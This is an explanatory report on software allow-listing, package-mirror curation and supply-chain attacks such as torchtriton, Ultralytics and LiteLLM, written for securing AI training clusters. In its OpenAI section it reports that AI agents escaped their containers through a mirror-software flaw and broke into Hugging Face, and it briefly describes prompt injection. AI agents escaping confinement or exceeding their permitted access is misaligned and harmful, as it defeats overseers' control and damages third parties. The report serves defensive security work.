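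*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is OpenAI's fullest public description of the security of these clusters. It identifies unreleased model weights as the most important asset to protect. Admission controllers set a security baseline for each workload by limiting the container's privileges and network access. Some higher-risk tasks run under gVisor, a container runtime that adds another barrier between the program and the machine. Access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from several people and expires after a set time.

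OpenAI applies allow-by-exception to outbound traffic, so workloads can connect only to approved internet addresses. The company also uses private connections to cloud services where it can, which keeps the list of addresses short. Such a list is much easier to maintain than a list of approved programs, since a researcher may change a script ten times a day without needing a new address. It also directly limits where a thief could send the model weights.

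The post does not mention image signing or an authorised software list, or explain which registries or packages researchers may use. Several people must approve changes to the code that configures the infrastructure, but the post describes no such rule for research code. OpenAI also accepts that research sometimes requires exceptions with compensating controls. It may have software controls it did not publish, since it deliberately withheld details of how it detects attacks. Its admission controllers limit what a container can do, but the published evidence does not show that they check who approved the container.

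OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* (2025) discusses AI agents, which can run programs and use other tools on their own. It describes work to strengthen infrastructure, monitor agents and resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page redirect an agent. Agents make a list of authorised software harder to maintain because they can write and run new code far faster than a researcher can, without anyone reading it first.

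An OpenAI technical report from August 2026 describes how the company ran such agents. Each run had its own container with Python, a command line and, in some cases, the ability to install packages from internal mirrors. The company relied on separate network controls to contain whatever the agent did. In July, agents escaped through a flaw in the mirror software and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Signing the container image would probably not have prevented this, because the agents wrote their attack code after the container started.

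OpenAI responded mainly by strengthening isolation. High-risk or untrusted code written by models must now run inside virtual machines, which separate it from the host more strongly than ordinary containers do. Two independent layers of network controls surround these machines, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services they can still reach. The report's plans for securing research clusters also include automated attack tests and more monitoring, but not image signing or an authorised software list.

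OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) acknowledges that these changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the incident, the company paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume, which amounted to a temporary allow-by-exception policy for whole workloads. When the post appeared, a significant number of workloads involving the then-unreleased model Astra were still waiting to move to the new environments.

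## Poisoned Python packages and curated mirrors

Signing a container image does not help if a data-loading library is already malicious when the build service downloads it. Attackers have poisoned several packages that machine-learning teams use. Three of these cases help to compare four ways of allowing packages: by name, by publisher, by exact version and hash, or through a mirror that holds back new releases for a few days. The cluster installs its packages from the mirror, which is an internal copy of a public registry such as PyPI.

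### torchtriton, Ultralytics and LiteLLM

PyTorch, a widely used training framework, publishes experimental "nightly" builds alongside its stable releases. In 2022 the nightly builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers hosted on their own index. That December, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed it instead of the genuine one. According to PyTorch, anyone who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. The developers learned of it on 30 December, about five days after it appeared. Stable releases were unaffected.

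Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reports more than 2,300 downloads. When loaded, the package sent out details of the machine, the user's SSH keys (which allow logins to other machines) and files under about 100 kilobytes from the home folder. That size limit would have excluded model weights, but a stolen key might have given access to a machine that stored them. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports that the uploader claimed to be a researcher who meant no harm, but the stolen keys would have been exposed regardless of intent. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

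Ultralytics publishes popular image-recognition software. In December 2024, an attacker tampered with the automated workflow that builds and publishes its Python package. The first malicious release stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours and the second for one hour. Two days later, the attacker uploaded two more using an old publishing token the project had not revoked. The first of these was available for about eight hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

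Most of the malicious Ultralytics releases installed a cryptocurrency miner, which made them easy to notice. Users saw their processors running at full load, and one found that the code on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. No public count shows how many people downloaded the malicious versions. BeyondMachines' *Ultralytics YOLO11 AI model on PyPI hijacked to inject cryptominer* gives 260,000 downloads in 24 hours, but that figure appears to cover every version of the package. The third release sent messages back to the attacker, and *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports 100 of them from Linux machines in the first 43 seconds. Most came from automated builds that had installed the new version without anyone choosing it.

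Glenn Jocher, the head of Ultralytics, called the attack sophisticated and said it had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, which records where a release came from. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that William Woodruff, an engineer at a firm that helped build the signing system, disagreed. He said that the project's own workflow had produced valid records for the first two releases and that the attacker had used a publicly known weakness. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) supports his account of the records.

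LiteLLM is a library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. These collected SSH keys, database passwords and cloud credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner the maintainers ran in their build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

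LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the registry and received its first report 79 minutes after the upload. The malware was discovered partly by luck. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026), a bug in the malware crashed the machines it ran on, and a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for much longer.

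### Which lists would have blocked them

A list of approved package names would have stopped none of these attacks, because each attacker published under a name that a machine-learning team would already have approved. A team approves a project because of its past releases, but those reveal little about a new release if someone else has gained control of the project's publishing system. The list would still block most malware on PyPI, which arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones.

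Approval by publisher accepts a package only from whoever is supposed to release it. A rule that accepted torchtriton only from PyTorch's own index would have blocked the malicious package. On PyPI, the best evidence of a release's publisher is an attestation from the automated workflow that published it. Requiring one would have blocked the last two malicious Ultralytics releases, which had none, but not the first two, because the attacker had corrupted the genuine workflow. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for publishing from a registered workflow only after its attack, so requiring an attestation before then would probably have blocked its legitimate releases as well.

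Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested a softer version of this rule. pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, can refuse a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. With the rule on, 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages failed to install, 14 of them because of a single security fix that its maintainers had published by hand. Only 17.5 per cent of attacked packages had any earlier evidence to compare against. In the reconstructed incidents, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but in 15 of those cases the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence, which would have let the release through.

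Pinning means fixing the exact version and hash of each package a project uses. It would have blocked all the malicious releases for anyone who had pinned earlier, because a new release has a different hash. LiteLLM's own container image was unaffected because its build used fixed versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took the newest version.

Pins also have to change eventually, and an organisation that updates them during an attack will pin the malicious release. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, can make this more likely. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2 per cent of Dependabot's update schedules were daily. Users of PyTorch's nightly builds had the same problem because they wanted a new version every day.

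The table assumes that the organisation fixed its hashes before the attack and did not update them while it lasted.

| Malicious releases | Name | Publisher | Version and hash | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Not blocked | Blocked if tied to PyTorch's index | Blocked | Blocked only on the first day | Blocked |
| Ultralytics, first two | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
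| Ultralytics, last two | Not blocked | Blocked if the rule requires an attestation | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| LiteLLM | Not blocked | Probably not blocked in practice | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Hashes and waiting periods work well together. The hash keeps the approved file from changing, and the waiting period makes the organisation less likely to approve a malicious file.

### How a curated mirror works

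After the torchtriton attack, the security researcher Henrik Plate told SC Media that organisations could keep their own packages and copies of outside ones in a private repository. A simple mirror copies whatever the public registry offers, whereas in a curated mirror each release has to pass several steps before the cluster can install it.

Intake begins when the researcher requests her data-loading library. The mirror's software identifies the library's dependencies, downloads them along with the library, and records each file's source and hash. The mirror's operators should assign every package name to one source. If PyTorch's index is the only permitted source for a package, a stranger's upload to PyPI under the same name cannot replace it.

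The downloaded files then go into quarantine, a separate store from which the cluster cannot install, until the waiting period ends. That period is counted from the release's publication date. On PyPI, quarantine instead means blocking downloads of a project while administrators investigate suspected malware.

During the wait, the operators scan the files for known flaws and for suspicious behaviour, such as reading passwords during installation. They can also compare each package with the project's public source code. This would have exposed the first Ultralytics release, and LiteLLM's maintainers used it to check their earlier releases after they were attacked. The operators should pin and review their scanners like any other package, because the attacker got into LiteLLM through a compromised scanner.

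A person or an automated rule then approves the release and moves it to the store that the cluster uses. The operators should record the release's hash, who asked for it and the reason for any exception.

The researcher's project also needs a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package it uses, including dependencies. When she installs from it, the installer rejects any file with a different hash. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for recording installed packages, does not produce a true lock file because it leaves out the hashes. Lock files are long. When Willison (2026), a software developer, locked two packages and their dependencies, pip wrote 519 lines. A reviewer would do better to read only what changed since the last version.

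Mirror operators can easily neglect to remove malicious packages. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study in which malicious PyPI packages remained available from mirrors after researchers had discovered them. When a registry removes a release, the mirror's operators need to block their copy, search lock files and container images for its hash, and find every job that used it. If the malware could read credentials, they also have to replace those credentials, as LiteLLM's maintainers told affected users to do.

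However, the operators shouldn't copy every removal. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked the entire LiteLLM project during the attack, including its safe versions, and lifted the block only that evening. A mirror with its own copies could have kept supplying an older, approved version. If its software had deleted everything PyPI blocked, jobs that needed LiteLLM would have failed for the rest of the day.

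A curated mirror doesn't protect the cluster if researchers can install directly from PyPI, so the cluster's network has to block direct access to PyPI. The mirror also becomes a target, because it connects to both the internet and the cluster. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in such a mirror in July 2026.

### How long to wait

*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains the case for waiting before installing new releases. Attackers who take over a package rely on automated tools to install the malicious version in thousands of projects before anyone notices. A waiting period of *d* days protects the cluster from any malicious release that somebody discovers and removes within *d* days. It also delays every legitimate fix by up to *d* days.

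Santos-Grueiro provides the best evidence on how long to wait before admitting a new release, based on 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used stolen maintainer credentials. Half of the 41 malicious releases were online for 3.1 hours or less. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day wait 40, but the longer wait can delay every fix by another six days.

These figures probably overstate how well waiting periods work, because the sample includes only attacks that somebody discovered and documented. Also, ten of the 12 attacks were on npm, the JavaScript registry, not PyPI. *CHASE* (2026) cites a PyPI package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 until November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. No practical waiting period would have stopped it. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* similarly objects that a package's age is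 weak evidence of its safety. Sonatype sells security tools that compete with waiting, but the objection is sound, because an attacker who wanted a particular laboratory's weights could keep malicious code dormant until it reached the right machine.

Paterson objects on moral grounds, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, that waiting works because other people install the new release first and some of them get hacked. This happened with Ultralytics and LiteLLM, where users discovered the attacks when their machines misbehaved. But security firms also scan new releases without installing them on real systems. For example, trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx, a package that the LiteLLM attackers also poisoned. A laboratory that scanned packages during the waiting period and reported what it found would help people who don't wait.

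The risk of delaying a fix depends on the machine. A public web server may be attacked within hours of a fix's release, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. A training cluster behind several layers of network controls can usually wait longer, but a flaw in a library that reads untrusted data may still be urgent. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. A mirror's operators could do the same when a security advisory has been published, and have a person review the release immediately. They should not rely on the release notes alone, since an attacker can call any release a security fix.

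Seven days is the most common waiting period. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that use Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted its waiting period by the end of April 2026. Of the settings with a general delay, 64.3 per cent used seven days. For a cluster that holds valuable weights, seven days with an exception for urgent fixes seems reasonable. A seven-day wait would have blocked all the releases in the table above, whereas a one-day wait would have blocked torchtriton only for the first day.

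Researchers can also set a waiting period on their own machines. According to Willison, pip has supported a period counted back from the current day since April 2026, and uv, a newer installer, has done so since December 2025. However, a researcher in a hurry can override this setting with one command-line option, but can't override a mirror that doesn't yet offer the release.

### How well scanners detect malicious packages

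Research on malware scanners reports both the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless packages that a scanner flags, and the share of alerts that are false. The two are easily confused, but the second can be far higher because almost all packages are harmless.

*MalGuard* (2025), which describes a scanner for PyPI, illustrates the difference. The tool scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over more than five weeks and flagged 144. Reviewers confirmed 113 of these as malicious. The other 31 were mostly harmless test packages. About one alert in five was therefore false, although the tool flagged only around 0.05 per cent of the harmless packages.

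*PyFEX* (2026) reports even fewer false alerts. Its scanner flagged 222 packages, and manual checks confirmed 212 as malicious. The ten errors came mainly from the language model that classified each package's behaviour. It sometimes analysed the behaviour correctly but then produced the wrong label.

Older tools seem to raise many more false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites false-positive rates of 15 to 30 per cent for existing PyPI scanners, and more than 4,000 false alerts a week for analysts to check. People who receive that many alerts tend to switch the scanner off or make it less sensitive. The paper proposes a competing scanner, so it may emphasize the weaknesses of earlier ones.

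The right sensitivity for a malware scanner depends on how many packages it has to scan. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested one scanner in two environments for 37 days each. On 91,949 packages from PyPI, its developers set it to a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and it raised two false alarms a day while catching an average of 2.48 malicious packages. For a large software company that used 1,596 packages, they set the rate to 10 per cent, and it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day. A laboratory's mirror is closer in size to the company's set of packages, so its operators could make their scanner far more sensitive than PyPI could.

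All these counts are better evidence about false alarms than about missed malware, because nobody knows how many malicious packages the scanners overlooked. The PyPI trials also covered mostly newly uploaded packages, and most malware on PyPI comes as new projects. The main danger to a curated mirror is malicious code in a new release of an established package, which a scanner may be worse at detecting than malicious new projects.

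### How much review a mirror needs

Suppose a cluster uses 250 packages, each has a new release every 45 days, and each release takes 20 minutes to review. The mirror then receives about 5.6 updates a day (250 ÷ 45), and reviewing them takes about 1.9 hours a day, or roughly a quarter of one person's job.

Nobody seems to have publicly measured how often the full set of packages behind a current training framework changes, but some of those packages have new releases much more often than every 45 days. Ultralytics published version 8.3.41 in December 2024 and had reached 8.4.113 by 30 July 2026, according to its package page, *ultralytics 8.4.113* (Jocher and Qiu, 2026). If its developers used every number in the 8.4 series, they published at least 113 releases in 20 months, or about one every five days. If 20 of the 250 packages changed that often, the daily review would grow from 1.9 hours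 to three.

Batching helps most with these packages. If operators review only the newest version of each package once a month, a fast-changing package with six releases that month needs one review. The batched figures below assume that releases arrive at random times and that reviewing several releases' changes together still takes 20 minutes, which is probably optimistic. The company figures use the numbers of packages and false alarms measured in *One Detector Fits All*, but still assume the 45-day interval and 20-minute review.

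| Assumptions | Reviews per day | Reviewer's time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 250 packages, each releasing every 45 days | 5.6 | 1.9 hours |
| The same packages in monthly batches | 4.1 | 1.4 hours |
| 250 packages, 20 of them releasing every five days | 9.1 | 3.0 hours |
| The same packages in monthly batches | 4.4 | 1.5 hours |
| The company's 1,596 packages, each releasing every 45 days | 35.5 | 11.8 hours |
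| The company's packages, with a person checking only false alarms | 1.2 | 25 minutes |

Automated review reduces the company's workload the most, from one and a half full-time jobs to less than half an hour a day. Even if a noisy scanner flagged 30 per cent of the updates to 250 packages, a person would review fewer than two a day, in about 33 minutes. However, nobody looks at the releases that the scanner passes, so any malware it misses reaches the cluster once the waiting period ends.

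The 45-day interval may also be too short for ordinary business software. If the company's scanner flagged one harmless release in ten, 1.24 false alarms a day would mean only about 12 releases a day, or one per package every four months. Reviewing all of them would then take about four hours a day instead of nearly 12. A laboratory can measure its own rate by counting how many packages in its lock files had new releases over the past few months.

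In twenty minutes, a reviewer can check who published a release, whether it matches the public source, and what the scanner found. An attacker who hid malicious code in the public source under a trusted maintainer's name could pass all three checks. Twenty minutes is not enough to read a large release, and many machine-learning packages include compiled code that a reviewer cannot read.

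## Staff computers at Google and Anthropic, and Australian government departments

Researchers choose packages, edit code and start training jobs from their laptops. An attacker who takes over one of these laptops can log in to the cluster as the researcher and use programs that the cluster already permits, so even a strict allowlist on the compute nodes would not stop the attack. The torchtriton and LiteLLM malware collected SSH keys, which can give this kind of access. *Building a Healthy Fleet* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) calls Google's staff computers "the new perimeter", because attackers reuse the credentials on a machine and the trust that other systems place in it.

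An allow list on a researcher's laptop can block malware before it collects anything, but it can't stop a phishing page that tricks her into typing her password, because the page opens in a browser already on the list. Google, Anthropic and the Australian government have each published some information about how they apply allow lists to office computers.

### Santa on Google's Macs

Santa is an allow-listing tool for Macs that Google wrote for its own staff and released as open source in 2014. Mackness and Lucas (2017), in *Fleet management at scale*, put Google's fleet at nearly a quarter of a million computers on four operating systems. Caviness (2018), in *Managing Macs at Google Scale*, wrote that the Mac team managed nearly 100,000 assets.

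When someone starts a program, Santa intercepts the request and looks for a matching rule. According to North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, the current documentation, it checks five kinds of rule from the narrowest to the broadest and applies the first match:

1. A code directory hash identifies one signed version of a program.
2. A file hash identifies one exact file.
3. A signing ID covers every version of one program from one developer.
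4. A certificate covers everything signed with it.
5. A team ID covers everything from one Apple developer account.

This order lets an administrator allow everything from a publisher by its team ID but block the publisher's cloud-storage program by its signing ID. A few certificate rules can cover most of the programs an average employee uses, which keeps the list short. But Santa does not check whether a certificate has expired or been revoked, so if someone steals a publisher's key, administrators have to remove the rule themselves.

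Santa's mode usually determines what happens to a program that matches no rule. Monitor mode, Santa's version of audit mode, lets the program run and records it. Lockdown mode blocks it. Standalone mode holds it until the user approves it with a fingerprint, security key or password, and then adds a rule for that machine. This catches programs that start without the user's knowledge, but not programs that an attacker has persuaded the user to open. In *Getting Started with Santa*, a talk for Mac administrators, Houle (2020) describes the tool as a way to help protect users from themselves and does not expect it to stop every attack.

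### Programs that developers compile

Lockdown mode would be impractical for programmers without an exception, because every newly compiled program has a new hash. Santa lets administrators mark a compiler as trusted with a compiler rule, then examines each file the compiler writes. If the file is a Mac program, Santa creates a rule that allows it for six months, but only on the machine that produced it. A researcher can therefore compile a small data-preparation tool and run it immediately. North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* warns administrators to put the compiler rule on the last program that writes the file. This is usually the linker, which joins compiled pieces together, or Apple's signing tool.

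The compiler rule approves code that no one has reviewed. A malicious script already running on the researcher's laptop could give source code of its own to the trusted compiler and run the result. Limiting the rule to one machine keeps the compiled program from spreading to her colleagues' laptops, but the attacker may need only hers.

The interpreter gap also exists on Macs, but a separate Santa feature partly makes up for it. North Pole Security explains that administrators can specify which programs may read certain files, such as SSH keys and browser cookies. If only the SSH client may read the keys, a malicious Python package cannot simply copy them.

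### Voting on software at Google

Google concluded that a central team could not approve software for the whole company. *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* (Suh and Saltonstall, 2021) describes the alternative, Upvote, a system that let employees approve software by voting. Upvote worked with Santa on Macs and a commercial tool on Windows.

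When Santa blocked an unknown program, Upvote showed the user a report from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many malware scanners, and let the user vote to allow the program. Once the votes reached a local threshold, the program could run, but only for the people who had voted. Voting continued until it reached a much higher global threshold, after which anyone at the company could run the program. If anyone flagged the program as malware, voting stopped until an administrator had reviewed it. Administrators could also approve a publisher's certificate, and users could cast a single vote for all the programs inside an application.

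Suh and Saltonstall argue that the two thresholds limit any infection to the computers of people who voted. That defends well against malware that spreads widely, but less well against theft of model weights. Suppose an attacker sends a disguised plotting tool to four researchers on one team, and their four votes meet the local threshold. The tool then runs on four laptops with access to the cluster, and the attacker gains nothing by spreading it further. VirusTotal might not help, because a tool written for a single team may be new to every scanner.

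Google later added compiler rules and faster updates to Upvote, so an approved program could run within seconds instead of up to ten minutes. It also let people who build and run new programs ask to leave lockdown mode. If their request passed certain checks, their machine switched to monitor mode, which blocks only forbidden software. Suh and Saltonstall advise keeping these exemptions rare. But at an AI laboratory, the people most likely to ask for one are the researchers with access to the cluster.

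### Published figures on requests and blocks

Suh and Saltonstall's account shows that Google found voting worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much work voting took, because it gives no counts of requests, blocks or staff hours. North Pole Security's *Social Voting* (2026) claims that voting kept more than 100,000 Macs at Google in lockdown for over a decade. The company sells a successor to Upvote, and the exemptions left some machines in monitor mode, so the figure is best read as the approximate size of the fleet.

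Google stopped maintaining its version of Santa in 2025, according to a notice on the page for Google's *Santa*. The notice directs users to an actively maintained version, such as North Pole Security's. Santa's original creators founded that company, which has maintained its own version since 2024. Organisations that rely on Santa now depend on a much smaller company, although the code is still open source.

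Better numbers come from Figma, which makes design software. sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026), a third party's summary of Figma's own account, reports that Figma had about 150 rules for the whole company and a median of three personal rules per user. Ninety-five per cent of users had no more than three or four blocks a week, and users resolved over 90 per cent of blocks themselves.

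Figma automates much of the remaining work. Staff maintain about 200 package entries, each listing a program and its source. Every 30 minutes, an automated job fetches the current hashes from the official sources and turns them into Santa rules. There are now about 80,000 rules, or around 400 per package, probably because each version and processor type needs its own hash. Staff only need to review the 200 entries. However, the system could approve a poisoned release within half an hour of its publication, long before a seven-day wait on a package mirror would have ended.

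A rough calculation shows how much work self-service can save. Assume a laboratory has 1,000 staff who each have one block a week, and that each request takes a security engineer ten minutes. Engineers would need about 167 hours a week to handle every block, which is more than four full-time jobs, but only about 17 hours if users resolved 90 per cent themselves. To reduce requests beforehand, slides from MacSysAdmin, a conference for Mac administrators, suggest that administrators approve the most important applications, about 80 per cent of the list, while Santa is in monitor mode and leave the rest to votes after lockdown begins.

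### Anthropic's devices and its clusters

Anthropic put its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security measures into effect in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires these measures to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. They do not have to protect against state programmes that specifically target the company, or against insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore probably does not cover a dishonest researcher on the training cluster.

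Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists staff devices first among six routes an attacker might use. The company says it has introduced binary allow-listing, which together with monitoring software "blocks execution of less sophisticated malware on Anthropic devices". Limiting the claim to less sophisticated malware is reasonable, since a skilled attacker could use scripts or programs already on the list. Anthropic does not say how many devices the list covers, how many programs are on it, or how often it blocks something.

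The policy appears to call for more than protected laptops. It includes "binary authorization" among the measures expected for securing the systems and software used to develop models, which could include training clusters. But Anthropic's May 2025 report lists allow-listing on staff devices under the same part of the standard. The company may therefore consider the expectation met without checking programs on its compute nodes.

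Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) includes an earlier, non-binding plan from October 2024 to enforce binary authorisation "on every endpoint", which usually means laptops, phones and similar devices. The plan included a strict approval process for any software that staff need to install locally. It also called for a full software inventory, a scan of every incoming package so that staff could download only safe ones, and a record of where each package came from.

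By May 2025, Anthropic had dependency scanning, package verification and a build process that checks signatures. The build process follows SLSA, a framework for showing how and where software was built. These checks could protect a cluster from some tampered packages, but the company does not say whether researchers can bypass them by installing directly from PyPI.

Anthropic is more specific about controls on the weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The company also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. In its announcement, Anthropic says it borrowed allow-listing from other security-conscious organisations, but considers the bandwidth limit more particular to protecting weights. The limit applies whichever program sends the data, so it doesn't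 require a list of programs. At an assumed limit of ten megabytes a second, one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours to leave.

Anthropic also planned to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and to measure whether staff close exceptions on time. Exceptions were to be expected, since the company had just introduced more than 100 new controls. The plan applied to all of these controls, not just allow-listing. Anthropic did not publish its number of exceptions.

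In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced public risk reports, and it made three further revisions by the end of May. The log entries for these versions cover capability thresholds, outside review and similar matters, but not allow-listing. Together, the 2024 plan, the 2025 policy and the 2025 report establish that Anthropic uses an allow list on staff devices, but not whether its training clusters block unlisted programs.

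### Application control in the Australian government

Australia has several years of figures for a whole government. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber security agency, recommends eight safeguards called the Essential Eight. One is application control, ASD's name for allow-listing. The others include software updates, backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

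ASD rates each safeguard from Maturity Level 0 to Level 3, and an organisation's overall level is that of its weakest safeguard. For application control, Level 1 covers workstations, Level 2 adds internet-facing servers, and Level 3 adds other servers, which would include most compute nodes in a training cluster. Departments and similar bodies have had to reach Level 2 on all eight safeguards since July 2022, and ASD's *Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture November 2023* (2023) was the first to measure them against that requirement.

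The latest figures are for 30 June 2025 and appear in ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). They come from a survey that 94 per cent of Australian government entities answered, including some that are not required to reach Level 2. ASD plans to publish the next report by the end of 2026.

| Financial year | Level 2 or higher for application control | Level 2 or higher for all eight |
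|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 36% | 15% |
| 2024–25 | 48% | 22% |

More than half of the entities therefore fell short on application control in the latest year. Compliance was lower for multi-factor authentication, with only 34 per cent of entities reaching Level 2. The figure was 46 per cent for restricting administrator rights and 81 per cent for controls on Microsoft Office macros.

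ASD attributes the fall in 2023–24 to stricter rules it introduced in November 2023. To reach Level 2, an entity must now review its application control rules every year and apply Microsoft's recommended blocklist, previously a Level 3 requirement. ASD made the change because attackers increasingly "live off the land", misusing programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own. An allow list with broad rules would let many of those programs run, so ASD in effect requires a deny list as well.

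Many of the entities behind the fall of 21 percentage points probably still had a list but had not applied the blocklist or had not reviewed their rules within the year. ASD does not publish separate figures for the two requirements, so the number of lists neglected in this way is unknown. The group of entities that answered also changed, since only 87 per cent took part in 2023.

Old technology is another common reason for falling short. In 2025, 59 per cent of entities reported that it had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71 per cent a year earlier. They mostly blamed a lack of dedicated funding or a workable replacement. These answers cover all eight safeguards, so they do not show how often old systems prevented allow-listing.

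Even before the current rules, making a control mandatory did not by itself get departments to implement it. iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight* reports that the government moved to make all eight safeguards mandatory after years of poor compliance with an earlier set of four, which also included allow-listing.

Even the 48 per cent figure may be too high, because entities assess themselves and can count compensating controls. ASD carried out only seven of its own maturity assessments in 2024–25. Results also depend on the measure used. In a separate assessment of protective security, 92 per cent of entities were rated "Effective" overall and 79 per cent were rated "Effective" for technology security, although only 22 per cent had reached Level 2 on the Essential Eight (ASD 2026).

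### Who does the work, and how exceptions build up

| Organisation | Who approves software | Published measure of the work | Known ways round the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Users by voting; administrators for certificates and compilers | None | Exemption from lockdown mode |
| Figma | Automated rules, users and administrators | Over 90% of blocks resolved by users | Personal rules |
| Anthropic | Not published; the 2024 plan called for a strict approval process | None | Exceptions exist, but their number is not public |
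| Australian government | Each entity makes its own arrangements | Share of entities at each level, not hours of work | Compensating controls |

The companies that describe their methods in detail moved most routine approvals away from central staff. Otherwise, each new application needs a support ticket, and often each update does too. North Pole Security warns that staff who face a queue of these tickets learn to work around the block. The company has a product to sell, but university administrators have described similar pressure from individual software requests.

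Exceptions accumulate because granting one solves an immediate problem, while removing one may break somebody's work. King and colleagues recommend that every exception be measurable and have a time limit. They conclude that if staff keep renewing an exception, the control is not working, and its designers should change it or reconsider its purpose.

A time limit helps much less if renewal is easy. Suppose a laboratory grants ten new exceptions a week and each lasts 13 weeks. Without renewals, the number open settles at 10 × 13 = 130. If staff renew a share *r* of exceptions at each expiry, the average life of an exception becomes 13 ÷ (1 − *r*) weeks. Renewing half of them doubles the number open to 260, and renewing nine in ten eventually raises it to 1,300. In all three cases the laboratory could truthfully report that every exception has an expiry date, so the renewal rate is a more useful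 figure to ask for.

Santa now has a narrower kind of exception. According to North Pole Security, a developer who runs into an unexpected block can ask for a few minutes in monitor mode, after which the machine automatically returns to lockdown. An attacker could still use those minutes, but the exception cannot stay open for years. Users' personal rules need similar time limits. With a median of three each, 1,000 users would have about 3,000 such rules, and some would remain after they were no longer needed.

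### From laptops to clusters

Voting works when several people want the same program, but a researcher's training script has one author, changes several times a day, and may never run on anyone else's machine. With a threshold of one vote, she would approve her own code, and with three, two colleagues would have to review every edit. Votes could work for Python packages that many teams use, but a curated mirror allows better checks on those.

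Publisher rules also suit Macs better. Apple gives developers a signing identity, but most Python packages on a Linux cluster have no equivalent that the operating system checks. In 2018, King and colleagues observed that Linux had no built-in means of preventing malware. Tools such as fapolicyd have since improved this, but Google's success with Macs is weak evidence that the same approach would work on Linux GPU nodes. For the servers behind its products, Google uses the code review and build checks on Borg. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* also describes controls on administrators' access.

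Like staff computers, clusters need to run newly compiled code, and Santa's compiler rules come closest to solving this problem. A similar rule on a GPU node could allow the helper libraries that a training framework compiles during a run, which fapolicyd blocks by default. But Santa's rule is valid only on the machine that did the compiling, and a cluster may compile a library once and load it on 1,000 nodes. Operators would need to pass the approval securely between nodes or have each node compile its own copy. Either way, a malicious script in the same job could also use the compiler.

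Some of the practical experience carries over to training infrastructure. On any kind of machine, operators can start in audit mode, generate routine rules automatically and make exceptions expire quickly. The login servers in the access zone resemble office servers, so they are a sensible place to begin. Google continually checks the state of staff computers and reduces the access of any that fail. A laboratory could similarly refuse cluster logins from any laptop whose allow list is switched off or in monitor mode.

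The laptop allowlist is much easier to maintain if researchers program on the cluster. Their laptops then need little more than a browser, an editor and an SSH client, which change slowly and come from known publishers. But the new packages, compiled extensions and half-finished scripts all move to the cluster, where they run much closer to the model weights.

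## The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 draft standard would keep researchers' newest and least-tested code away from the model weights. Machines with direct access to the weights would run only code that had passed testing and carried an approved signature. Elsewhere on the same isolated network, researchers and AI systems could run unreviewed code, but only in a confined environment.

### RAND's five security levels

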